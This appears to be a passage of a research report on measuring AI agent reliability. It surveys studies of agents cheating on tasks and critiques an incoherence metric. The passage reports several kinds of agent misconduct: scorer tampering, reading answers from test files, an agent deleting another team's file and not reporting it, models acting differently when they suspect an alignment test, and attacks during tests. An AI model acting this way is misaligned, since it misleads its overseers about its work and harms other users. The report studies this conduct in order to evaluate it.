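Low rates don't necessarily show restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but the main reason in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, so it might attack where doing so is easier. The newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The researchers therefore can't tell whether these models had improved or had recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently with real ones.

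### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

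InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports how often models cheated in Gray Swan's runs: GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Grok had come third, behind Claude Opus 5.5, when Cognition launched the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Stronger models may well cheat less on the whole, but a buyer could not have learned from Grok's coding score that it cheated in about half of these runs.

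Accuracy scores can also include passes obtained by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 records of 22 models working on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. In the other passes, they had, for example, looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files. The strictest instructions against cheating cut its frequency from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the warnings increased cheating in four models.

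Cheating rates also depend on whether neighboring agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may therefore cheat more often in a team.

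Cheating is only part of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% concern overeagerness, 17% destructive actions, and 6% reward hacking, the usual term for gaming a score. The reports are unverified, and they can't give a failure rate because they don't include a count of the runs that went well. But they suggest that an agent that very rarely cheats could still often do more than its user asked.

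### A conclusion about agents drawn partly from exam questions

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice results as part of an argument about how advanced agents will fail. They ask whether these agents will consistently pursue the wrong goal or behave in ways that serve no goal.

They split a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average result, and variance, which is how much its results differ between runs:

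error = bias² + variance.

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, which is bias² plus variance. Suppose agent A's patches pass a certain unit test in 80% of runs. Its average result is 0.8, 0.2 short of a perfect 1, so bias² is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80%. Agent B has the same accuracy and total error, but its incoherence is zero because it fails the same tests in every run.

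Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and a set of safety questions, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Even among attempts at the same SWE-bench task, runs with more actions than usual were less consistent than shorter ones, although their average scores were similar.

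This part of the argument holds up well for agents because it doesn't depend on multiple choice. It doesn't show that working longer causes the inconsistency, though, since a model may work longer when it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues have a weaker argument for their conclusion that scale alone probably won't remove incoherence in more capable models. To compare language models of different sizes, they gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. They also ran a simulation and surveyed people's impressions, but neither tests agents on real work. The incoherence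 measure can also rise because a model gets better. For a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves from 50% to 90% becomes more "incoherent" while making far fewer errors.

The last step is to predict that future systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Exam answers offer little support for this. A model that always picks the same wrong option in GPQA has a fixed mistaken belief or a habit, and neither is a goal. The safety questions are more relevant, but they only record models' answers, and Mythos 5's answers predicted its actions poorly. Its attacks were also consistent, continuing in every observed run with all 16 additions to its summary.

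Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. AISI's researchers suspect that Mythos 5's attacks came from a drive to complete tasks, which would fit that case. So the study is evidence of how variable long runs are, but much weaker evidence of which failures will be the most dangerous.

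### How to find out what simple scores predict

Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmarks to predict agents' average scores, and researchers could use the same approach to predict reliability. They would need perhaps 30 agents from several developers, with multiple-choice, written-answer and single-run coding scores for each. Every agent would then attempt 100 new tasks at least ten times each, with reworded instructions in some runs and broken tools in others. Some tasks should be impossible to complete within the rules, so that the only correct response is to stop and report that. Others should offer a tempting shortcut that breaks a rule.

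The researchers could fit their predictions to the older agents and test them on the newest. They would need to compare the results with a prediction based only on release date and model size. If the simple scores improved on that prediction for pass^8 but not for rule-breaking, a buyer could use them to shortlist agents but would still have to test for rule-breaking separately. Gray Swan's results make this outcome seem more likely than one in which the scores predict both.

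Rule-breaking would be the hardest part to measure. Models that recognize a test may behave better in it, so some of the evidence would have to come from records of ordinary use. Detecting rare violations also takes very large samples. An agent that breaks no rule in 500 runs, the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, could still break a rule about once every 170 runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.
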